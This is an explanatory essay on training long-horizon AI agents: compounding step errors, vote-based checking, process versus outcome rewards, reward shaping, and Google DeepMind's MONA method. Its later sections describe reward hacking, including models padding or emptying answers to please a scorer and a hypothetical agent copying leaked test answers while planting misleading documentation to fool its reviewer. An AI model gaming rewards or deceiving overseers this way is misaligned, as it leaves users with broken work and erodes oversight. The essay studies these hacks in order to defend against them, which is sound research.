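With $p$ at 0.99 and $c$ at 0.9, $q$ is about 0.999, and $q^{40}$ is 96%. The same calculation works for longer stretches if $p$ is the probability that the whole stretch is right. The table gives the probability that the finished pipeline is right and, in brackets, the average number of steps the agent carries out, including those it redoes.

| Checks | Each step right 99% of the time | Each step right 90% of the time |
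|---|---|---|
| None | 67% (40) | 1.5% (40) |
| After every step, catching 90% of wrong steps | 96% (40) | 64% (44) |
| After every ten steps, catching 90% of faulty stretches | 96% (44) | 50% (97) |
| After every ten steps, catching 50% of faulty stretches | 81% (42) | 7% (59) |

With the more accurate agent, the engineer does as well by checking every ten steps as by checking every step, and gives four or five ratings instead of 40. This works only if ten steps are as easy to judge as one. If the engineer misses half the faulty stretches, the success rate drops to 81%. This is a reason to make each stretch only as long as the overseer can evaluate accurately. With the less accurate agent, checking every step has a further advantage, because a mistake wastes one step of work rather than ten.

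These figures apply when errors are independent and checks never reject good work. False alarms mainly make the task take longer. If the engineer wrongly rejected 10% of correct steps, the 99% agent would carry out about 45 steps on average instead of 40, and its success rate would stay close to 96%. Dependent errors are more damaging. An agent that deletes sales without a customer number because it mistakes them for junk will probably delete them again on the second try, and an engineer who overlooked the deletion once will probably overlook it again.

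Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation round to ask how long a task an agent can complete with a given probability $s$. If every step is right with probability $p$ and no error is ever repaired, the answer is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its success rate to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a task of 693 steps. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps therefore lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long with the same odds.

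They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. The models received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In every turn they got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

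The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because they were reading their own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put more wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models made more errors at turn 100. When the researchers corrected the earlier turns, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors back. Models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Deleting the history helped the models that did not reason first.

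The reasoning models could also do many more steps in one reply. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, so the figures don't show what current ones can do. A more lasting lesson is that checking a step stops a wrong result from going forward and keeps the error out of the record that the agent reads before its next step.

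### A million steps without an error

If a long history of mistakes causes more mistakes, a designer can start every step without that history. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this approach in its most extreme form to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

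The experimenters used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Only the move and position from each reply carried over to the next prompt. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and the experimenters did not train it further.

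The check was a vote. For each move, the system collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the answer that first leads by $k$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose $p$ is 99%. With a lead of three, a wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, so the whole solution has a 34% chance of being perfect. With a lead of four, the chance is 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which is why the method works on such long tasks. GPT-4.1 mini made fewer errors than in this example, roughly one in a thousand when its replies were short, and a lead of three was enough for it to solve the puzzle without a wrong move.

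Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. The system discarded every reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, even if a program could have repaired the format. Such replies often came after the model's reasoning had gone wrong, and they made it more likely that the first two votes on a move would both be wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

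In this system, the smallest possible step was also the cheapest. Two replies count as the same vote only if they match exactly, which happens less often when each reply contains more moves. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per reply. A human overseer doesn't need replies to match, so this is not a reason to avoid giving the engineer larger steps to judge.

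Few real jobs resemble the Towers of Hanoi. The experimenters supplied a strategy that was known to work, so nobody had to discover how to divide the task. The model needed only the positions of the disks and the last move, whereas a model working on a half-built pipeline also needs the reasons for dozens of earlier choices. Every move had one right answer under the strategy, and the experimenters could compute it in advance to measure how often each model was wrong. In a pipeline, two good repairs of step 7 might not share a line of code, and a program that compares text would count them as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They distinguished carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and tested only the former. In a preliminary experiment, some agents proposed ways to split a task and others voted on the proposals. This gave promising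 results on multiplying large numbers, though that task is very different from rebuilding a pipeline.

### When a few steps are much harder than the rest

The moves in the Towers of Hanoi are also about equally easy. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces have to change places along a strip. They again supplied the strategy. Most moves were nearly free of errors, but on a few the model o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move and then miscopied the board, omitting one piece from a long row of the same colour.

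Voting makes such a step worse. By the formula above, a model that is right 40% of the time will be right only 23% of the time after a vote that requires a lead of three, and requiring a larger lead lowers this further. Each step starts only from the previous winning answer, so later steps cannot correct an error. The single-move method failed on puzzles with 12 or more pieces a side, which take at least 168 moves. Average accuracy per step would not have predicted this, because nearly all the steps were easy.

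Pushkin and Abbé got further with somewhat larger steps. When the votes on a move disagreed, their system had the model write out a sequence of eight moves from the current position and another from the position before it. The system discarded any sequence that contradicted the moves already made, then counted which move each remaining sequence gave at the disputed point. When the model misread a position as a starting point, it often got that position right after reaching it from an earlier one. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces a side, which take 195 moves, using nearly five times as many tokens as single-move voting.

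Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models fail on mostly different moves. For the pipeline company, this suggests checking the agent's work with a different model rather than another copy of the agent. It also suggests having the engineer spend more time on some steps than others. If most of the 40 steps are routine and three involve judgement about messy records, reading those three closely may be more useful than skimming all 40.

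### Where division goes wrong

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that the job is done correctly if every step is correct. That depends on whether the task was divided well, which is hard to tell by checking single steps.

Steps that are each acceptable may not work together. Suppose that in step 12 the agent stores the time of every sale in universal time, and in step 26 it groups sales by day as if the times were local. An engineer who reads either step alone will find competent code, but the daily figures are wrong because sales near midnight are counted on the wrong day. A fuller hand-over would help, as would a check at step 30 that runs both parts together on a few sales with known dates. A designer has to plan such checks separately, because someone rating one step at a time has no reason to run them.

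An early division can also leave out a necessary step. Suppose the designer assigns the first ten steps by source, to the tills, the website and the warehouse, and forgets that refunds come from the payment company. If the agent does every assigned step correctly, all 40 pass, and so do the first three checkpoints, because the designer based those checks on the same incomplete list. Only the hidden-data test shows that revenue is too high. In a task without such a test, like Ought's literature review, the omission could go unnoticed indefinitely. It is therefore worth having someone who didn't make the division compare it with the original request before training begins, and letting the agent report that a step seems to be missing.

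If a step is too large, the overseer may not notice that the rating has become worthless. An engineer faced with 3,000 lines of new code will still give a score, probably based on whether the program runs and how sensible the agent's description sounds, and training will then reward those things. The company can check for this by planting known faults in some steps and counting how many the engineer finds. This also provides a measured value of $c$ for the calculation above. If the engineer finds few of the faults, the step needs to be smaller or the engineer needs better tools.

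For some tasks, much of the quality can be judged only from the whole. The book summaries that Wu and colleagues trained a model to write often read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but this is clear only from the rest of the chapter, and the model summarized it as a marriage proposal. A larger passage would have prevented that mistake, but it would not have helped with a detail in a mystery novel that seems trivial until the last chapter, or with a resentment that builds up through dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary to keep. A summary that leaves out any one of these remarks is still a good summary of its passage, so a rater who sees only the passage would be right to give it a high score.

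## Scoring the steps

Once the company has decided where each step of the rebuild ends, it needs a way to score each one. The engineer can read the work, a program can test the state the step leaves behind, a trained model can imitate the engineer's scoring, or an algorithm can infer the score from the result of the hidden-data test. These methods differ greatly in cost and in the mistakes they produce, and also in whether they would penalise an agent for cheating its way to a good result.

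### Human labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of step and outcome feedback on a language task. They used grade-school word problems, treated each line of a solution as a step, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correct answers whose written reasoning contains at least one wrong step.

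Researchers had one model write many solutions and repeatedly trained it on those that reached the right number. They trained a second model to imitate full solutions written by people. The models had similar final-answer errors, at 23.5% and 22.3%, although training the first required only the answer to each problem. Their trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%. In one problem, the models had to work out how many face masks a man used in two days if he used six a day. The first model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12, a solution that earns full outcome reward because the final answer is correct.

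The size of the gap is uncertain because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The outcome-trained model's trace error was 7.9% if both raters had to object to a step and 31.7% if one objection was enough. For the imitator, the range was 4.8% to 18%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score another model's work. To train a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, producing 9,856 step labels. A second reward model was trained only on final answers to predict, at each step, whether the solution would end correctly. Its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels (77%), probably because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. When this second reward model chose among the outcome-trained model's solutions, trace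 error was 12.4%. When it also supplied the training reward, trace error fell to 5.5%. The best model trained on human step labels had a trace error of 3.8%. Correct reasoning therefore required either process feedback or a reward model that approximated it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels, using harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. Labellers marked each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one, producing about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had wrong answers but got high scores from the current process reward model, so each revealed a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

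The finished reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Given many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent science and maths exams, it picked a correct solution for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

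Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used their large reward model instead of human labellers to label the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. They suggested that the earlier study had found similar final-answer errors for the two methods because it used few step labels, and a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

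Lightman and colleagues showed that their reward model's step scores are good for choosing among finished solutions. They did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Serving as a reward is a harder test, because training pushes a model toward whatever scores well.

In an early phase of the project, labellers rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from one chosen at random among those with the best rating. Solutions built this way often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. The company's engineer should therefore score how useful a step is as well as whether it contains a mistake.

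Labelling steps by hand takes a lot of time. An engineer who spends five minutes on each step needs 3 hours 20 minutes for one attempt at the rebuild, and about 427 hours for eight groups of 16 attempts. Human labels also contain errors. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labels because raters disagreed or the problem was ambiguous, and Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who agreed with the researchers on 75% of test questions. The labellers in both studies knew the correct final answer, but an engineer reading a half-finished pipeline does not know it.

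### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

A trained process reward model can score a step in seconds, which seems to let developers collect the engineer's judgement once and reuse it many times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried this and gave it up. DeepSeek rewarded the first version of its reasoning model only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked the answer against a known solution or ran the code on test cases. During training, the model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

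DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and people could not label enough steps by hand. DeepSeek also concluded that training against a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Developers then have to keep retraining the scorer, which takes more computation than the step scores seemed to justify.

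The last objection applies to any learned score, and DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome scores for reasoning tasks. It used learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can check, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek also said that its failures did not prove that process reward models can't work. It found these models good at ranking finished answers, the use that Lightman and colleagues had tested.

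When DeepSeek rewarded only answers, its first model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

An agent's work is easier to divide into steps than free-form reasoning, because the environment responds to each command, but those steps may be harder to judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers estimate this from the eventual outcome.

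### Labels estimated from results

Researchers usually make that estimate by having a model continue from the step several times and counting how many continuations succeed, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. In the version *SCAN* (2025) describes, a step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. *SCAN* attributes most wrong labels to the limitations of the model that writes the continuations.

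Those limitations matter a great deal on a long task. Suppose the pipeline agent repairs step 7 properly and has a 90% chance of getting each of the remaining 33 steps right. A continuation succeeds with probability $0.9^{33}$, or 3.1%. If the company runs eight continuations, there is a 78% chance that all of them fail and the good repair gets the label "incorrect". Producing that one label also takes 264 additional steps. The method is much more reliable near the end of the task. After a correct step 38, the chance that all eight continuations fail is about two in a million.

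A wrong step can also be labeled correct. If the agent deletes the sales at step 7 but happens to restore them at step 15 in one continuation, the deletion counts as correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes both errors to labels that depend on what the agent does later, when they should depend only on the step. A better agent would therefore produce different labels for the same work.

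It may be cheaper to train a judge of steps using only the correctness of final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to think through a solution and predict whether the solution's answer is right, and rewards only the prediction. The model also gets better at judging steps, similar to the outcome-trained reward model in the work of Uesato and colleagues. This relies on the correctness of the steps determining the outcome, which is more often true in mathematics than in most work.

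### What happens when a model trains against a learned score

Later experiments support DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes language models trained with step scores as their reward. Some learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that the scorer rated highly, while others wrote a single step of reasoning and stopped. In a further run, these trivial answers disappeared, but the model put its whole solution into one long step.

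Multiplying step scores can encourage a model to write fewer steps. If the scorer gives every step a 98% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a one-step solution scores 0.98. Adding the scores encourages more steps, because each one earns something. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns of models that pad their work with wordy, empty steps, and rates process reward models as easier to exploit than outcome rewards. Its comparison assumes that the outcome reward is based on a known right answer, so it reflects the advantage of checking an answer over predicting whether it is correct as much as the advantage of scoring outcomes over scoring steps.

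A company that trains against a process reward model needs a second measurement to detect the problem. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tracks both the reward model's average score and the true accuracy of the answers throughout training. For the pipeline, the second measurement would be the share of attempts that pass the hidden-data test. If the step scores keep rising while that share stays flat or falls, the agent is probably learning to exploit the reward model.

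### Running the final checks early

If a program tests the work directly, there is no learned scorer for the AI system to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes checks that are based on the declared types of a program's inputs and outputs and need no step labels. Such checks take little compute, but they cover only the requirements someone thought to write down. If the company checks that every sale in the clean table has a customer number, a system that deletes the sales without one at step 7 will pass.

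Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, start from the checks that developers already have. Many agent tasks end with a list of tests on the final state, and a program can run the same tests after every step. In their example, a user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off the gym and work alarms, which gives three checks. Progress, written $\Phi$ (phi), is the share of checks that pass. The reward for step $i$ is the change in progress multiplied by a constant $c$, which they set to 0.5:

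$$r_i = c\,(\Phi_i - \Phi_{i-1})$$

The return from step $i$ onwards, without discounting, is then the final outcome reward $R$ plus the progress still to come:

$$G_i = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{i-1})$$

Suppose a group has three attempts. The first reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. The second moves the wake-up alarm and turns off the gym alarm but forgets the work alarm. The third completes the whole task. An outcome reward gives them 0, 0 and 1. Adding the progress rewards gives total scores of 0, 0.333 and 1.5, which lets the algorithm treat the two failures differently.

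It then calculates each step's credit as the sum of two parts. The first compares the attempt's total score with those of the other attempts in the group, and is the same for every step in the attempt. The second compares the return from that step with the average return over all steps of all three attempts, which is 0.667 here. This credit determines how training changes the step's probability. The results for the attempt in which the AI system forgot the work alarm are as follows.

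| Step | Progress afterwards | Reward | Return | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | −0.686 |
| Move the wake-up alarm | 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 | −0.686 |
| Turn off the gym alarm | 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.853 |
| Declare the task complete | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −1.019 |

All four numbers are negative because another attempt in the group succeeded, but the premature declaration gets the lowest. Both steps of the attempt that changed nothing get −1.443. Reading the list earns no reward, but it gets as much credit as the useful step that follows because all the progress comes after it. Even in a group where every attempt failed, this method would favour the attempt that completed two of the three requests.

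Ma and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, using models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters and three training runs for each. The smallest model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks with the method, compared with 66.3% after ordinary outcome training and 67.5% with the best outcome-only method. With the largest model, the method beat the best outcome-only method by only 0.2 percentage points on the standard tasks and 1.4 on a harder set. Larger models fail less often, so progress checks have less missing information to supply. The benefit might return on tasks as hard for the large model as these were for the small one.

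Another variant added final progress to each attempt's total score without crediting it to particular steps. This did not reliably beat plain outcome rewards, so the gain came from crediting progress to the step where it occurred.

Discounting made a larger difference. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 instead of 1, completion rates on the standard tasks fell by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for the three model sizes. Every additional step cut the credit for earlier steps by 5%, so among successful attempts at the same task, the shortest nearly always got the most credit. The agents learned to take fewer steps, even on tasks that needed more. On hard tasks, the middle-sized model's success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

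The method requires access to the environment's state and checks that begin to pass at different times. The hidden-data test alone would not be enough for the rebuild, because it compares finished tables and progress would stay at zero for most of the episode. The company would have to add checks for the earlier stages, such as one for each source the pipeline reads correctly. Those checks would favour the designer's order of work, and an agent that found a better order might show no progress until late.

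### Why a progress bonus must be able to go down

Suppose the company instead simply gives a bonus of 0.5 whenever the test at one of the first three checkpoints changes from failing to passing. An honest agent collects 1.5 in bonuses and 1 for passing the hidden-data test, a total of 2.5. Another agent passes the first checkpoint at step 10, then spends the remaining 30 steps repeatedly breaking and repairing one of its source readers. It collects the bonus 15 more times and finishes with 8 points, even though it hasn't built a working pipeline.

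If some attempts happen to break a reader and then fix it, they score higher than attempts that leave it alone, so training makes that sequence more common even if the agent didn't plan it.

The reward in *ProCredit* avoids the problem because it is negative when progress falls. It is based on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. They showed that a designer can add the following reward to every step without changing which policies are best:

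$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the step, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in training. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. When the algorithm adds up these rewards over an episode, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel:

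$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-1}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_i) - \Phi(s_{i-1})\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0.5 for each checkpoint test that currently passes and $\gamma$ is 1, the agent loses 0.5 for breaking the source reader and earns 0.5 for repairing it. The cycle therefore earns nothing, however often the agent repeats it.

The theorem also requires the potential to be zero in terminal states. The final step of an episode then subtracts any remaining potential, so the potential's total contribution to the reward depends only on the starting state, which is the same for every attempt. Without this condition, the agent is rewarded for where it stops. For example, suppose an agent has passed three checkpoints and can either stop, which is certain to fail the hidden-data test, or try a rewrite that has an even chance of passing everything and otherwise ruins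 all the earlier work. If the agent keeps its potential at the end, stopping is worth 1.5 and the rewrite is worth half of 2.5, or 1.25. If the final potential is zero, stopping is worth 0 and the rewrite 0.5, the same as with the outcome reward alone.

Ma and colleagues deliberately break this condition. If the last step subtracted all the credit for progress, every failed attempt would again have the same total score, and comparing attempts would lose the information they wanted to add. They prove that keeping the credit for progress does no harm when some policy can complete the task with certainty, as was true of their training tasks. Nobody can promise that such a policy exists for the rebuild, so the company would be accepting some preference for safe partial work.

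Another remedy is to reward each condition only once. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a list of conditions for each type of task before training, such as finding a relevant fact or completing a required operation. One of its rewards is given only when a step meets a condition that no earlier step has met. This reward would give nothing for repairing a broken reader, but it would not penalize breaking it. *TRCA* also uses a second reward that judges each step separately and can reward the same condition repeatedly, so the combination does not rule out the cycle of breaking and repairing.

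Partial credit of this kind is most useful early in training. When Zhang and colleagues sampled attempts from a small untrained model on several long tasks, 96.5% of the attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried some useful signal, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

### Spreading the final result over the steps

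Other methods need no intermediate checks and instead divide credit for the final result among individual steps. GiGPO, which several of the 2026 studies build on, finds states that different attempts at the same task have in common. It compares what happened after each action taken from a shared state, credits the actions accordingly, and adds this to the credit for the whole attempt. If six attempts reach the same half-built pipeline, and those that repair the date formats next pass more often, the repair gets extra credit.

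The comparison is noisy because it includes the effects of everything that happened afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at an online shopping task that both clicked on the correct flavour of snack and both succeeded. GiGPO gave the click a credit of 3.33 in the attempt that finished in 8 steps and −1.51 in the one that visited other pages and took 23. AdaStep reduces the weight of step-level credit where later events explain most of the difference in results, which changed the two credits to 1.07 and 0.35.

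*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the mixture of step-level and attempt-level credit separately for each step, giving step-level credit more weight when the agent's response was less predictable. On simulated household tasks, a small model reached 96.9% success, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture, 85.9% for attempt-level credit alone and 84.6% for step-level credit alone. Shuffling the same weights among the steps lowered success to 88.5%, which suggests their placement mattered. The result comes from one training run, at the point where it scored best on the evaluation tasks, so the exact margins may not hold up.

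*ATTNSR* (2026) decides which steps mattered using the model's attention, a measure of which earlier text influenced its later output. Those steps earn a positive reward if the attempt did better than a running average, and a negative one otherwise. Success on household tasks rose from 91.2% to 97.1%, but results on a shopping benchmark were mixed. The added rewards do not have the form that the shaping theorem requires, so they could change which policy is best.

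All of these methods need some variation in the final results, but *ProCredit* can learn from a group in which every attempt failed, so it suits the rebuild better while the agent passes only 1.5% of the time. Once the agent succeeds regularly, spreading the final result across the steps may be good enough, and it avoids the work of writing the checks.

### Whether the score depends on the outcome

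Suppose the test system accidentally leaves the correct figures for the hidden month in a folder the agent can read. At step 15, the agent finds them and writes a program that copies them into the managers' tables. The pipeline will pass the hidden-data test but produce wrong figures next month.

With an outcome reward, this attempt earns 1, and training reinforces all 40 of its steps equally. Scores worked back from the outcome credit the copying specifically. Every continuation from step 15 now passes, so Monte Carlo estimation gives that step a success rate of 100%, compared with about 7% for an honest step 15. Copying makes all the tables correct at once, so a method that runs the final checks early would immediately give the agent its full progress reward. More precise credit speeds up learning to cheat, just as it speeds up learning to do honest work. The shaping theorem doesn't prevent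 this, because it guarantees that the best policy stays the same, even if that policy is to copy the answers.

An engineer who scores step 15 on its merits would give it 0, regardless of the later test result. For safety, judging steps independently of the outcome matters more than how many steps get a score, because an independent judge can penalise a step even when it leads to a perfect result. Scores derived from outcomes speed up learning but still reward whatever led to the outcome.

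Methods with the same name can produce different kinds of score. A process reward model trained on an engineer's labels approximates the engineer's judgement, but one trained on Monte Carlo labels approximates the chance of passing the test. An automatic check can be independent if somebody writes it to test how the agent worked, for example by confirming that the agent opened no files outside its own folder. A human rating can effectively be an outcome score if it is hindsight feedback, since an engineer who knows that the pipeline passed may look at the copying program less closely.

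The distinction matters little in school mathematics, because wrong reasoning seldom produces the right answer. Uesato and colleagues expected it to matter more in other domains, and gave the example of an assistant that raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

Independent judgement depends on how well the judge understands the agent's work. If the agent describes the copied figures as a "reference cache" and the engineer believes it, step 15 still gets a high score. The agent could prepare for this at step 12 by writing documentation that makes such a cache look normal. Training rewards that preparation only if the algorithm counts the rating for step 15 when it adjusts the agent's behaviour at step 12.

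## Limiting how far ahead training optimises

The documentation at step 12 and the copied figures at step 15 form a multi-step reward hack, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and includes at least two steps that are jointly necessary but not enough individually. If the agent copies the figures without preparing the documentation, the engineer gives step 15 a 0. If it writes the documentation but never copies the figures, the documentation earns it no extra reward. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief because raters like being agreed with.

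Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are far more possible sequences of steps than single steps, and early steps can undermine the checks on later ones. A long sequence can also take the agent into situations no overseer has seen, where ratings are least reliable. Developers mostly respond to reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward function so that it no longer rewards it. This works only if somebody can tell that the behaviour was bad. Developers also penalise models for drifting too far from their original behaviour, but the size of a change is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

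Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method that doesn't require anyone to detect the hack. Training adjusts each step using only the reward for that step, so it doesn't reinforce a deception at step 12 that raises the reward at step 15.

### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA builds on the approval-directed agents that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because it chooses actions for this rating rather than for their results, it acts well only as far as the overseer can recognise good actions. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less harm than they would in an agent that pursues a goal. If the overseer rates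 actions carelessly, the agent will probably do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work hard against its users and hide the problem.

For an action $a$ in state $s_i$, the expected return that ordinary training maximises is the current reward plus the average of the discounted later ones:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

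MONA removes the later rewards and adds a rating:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment, if there is one, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. With approval, the agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer considers useful when rating the earlier one.

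The training software needs only a small change. The agent attempts the whole task as usual. The software then cuts the record into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies the usual algorithm. Because the engineer rates recorded steps, the rating can take much longer than the agent's work. Farquhar and colleagues would even allow a research project to decide a single rating. They would also let the agent explain why its action is a good idea, though this gives it another way to mislead the overseer within the step. The rating should not depend on what actually happened after the action.

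The simple form of RLHF described earlier, in which people rate single replies, is already close to this. Limiting the horizon matters more for agents, because developers who train an agent on a long task usually let rewards from the end of the task affect its early steps.

### A two-step example

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A scorer checks whether each test is correct but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes. The numbers below are invented.

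| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Trivial tests | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.85 |

Ordinary training without discounting makes the trivial tests more common because their total score is higher, at 1.85 compared with 1.50 for the thorough tests. Myopic training compares only the first-step scores, which are 0.90 for the thorough tests and 0.85 for the trivial ones, so it makes the thorough tests more common. At the second step, it rewards the agent for writing a program that passes the existing tests, whether trivial or thorough.

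Ordinary discounting would not have solved the problem. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the thorough tests are worth $0.9 + 0.6\gamma$ and the trivial ones $0.85 + \gamma$, so the trivial tests are worth more whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.125. Designers of long tasks rarely use a discount factor anywhere near that low.

The scorer in this example has to give trivial tests a slightly lower score, but it doesn't have to work out why an agent might want them. If it gave them 0.95, myopic training would favour them as well. If it gave both kinds of test 0.90, myopic training would favour neither, and the agent would tend to keep its existing habits.

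### What the method does to the agent's incentives

Farquhar and colleagues state the general argument as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could earn the agent more of the reward that training counts. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing an action at step $i$ has a control incentive over every state and reward from that step to the end of the episode. Under MONA, it has one only over the state that the action immediately produces and the reward and approval for that action.

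The proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An incentive to control something exists if a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that training uses to adjust the action. In the pipeline, a path runs from the documentation at step 12 to the engineer's beliefs about the cache, and then to the rating for step 15. Under MONA, the documentation still influences the engineer, but training no longer uses the rating for step 15 to adjust step 12, so the path doesn't end at such a reward.

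The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the rating it is about to receive. It could write documentation that looks so useful that the engineer gives step 12 itself a high score. MONA is therefore meant to turn a multi-step problem into a single-step one, which Farquhar and colleagues argue is usually easier to detect and prevent.

The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained model could still carry out a hack. The first half of a hack may happen to be the step the overseer likes best, and the agent may then stumble on the second half. A model may also have learned to plan hacks in another part of its training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and offer no guarantee against them, though they think an agent is much less likely to find a hack by accident than when training optimises for it.

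They also proved that MONA finds an optimal policy for the whole task if the approval for each action equals the future reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect, and that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future reward that the expert would collect. Unlike an agent that simply imitates the expert, it can do better, because it takes whichever action would leave the expert in the best position, even if the expert would have chosen another.

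As with reward shaping, "best" means best according to the reward as written, so an overseer who predicted that reward perfectly would also approve of preparing to copy the leaked figures. The method's safety therefore comes partly from the overseer's approval differing from what the reward measures.

### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two language-model environments with two steps per episode, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared it with ordinary training on the same scores, including a separate score for the first step. The only difference was whether the second step's score affected training on the first step. The experiments therefore show the effect of changing the optimisation horizon while keeping step feedback the same.

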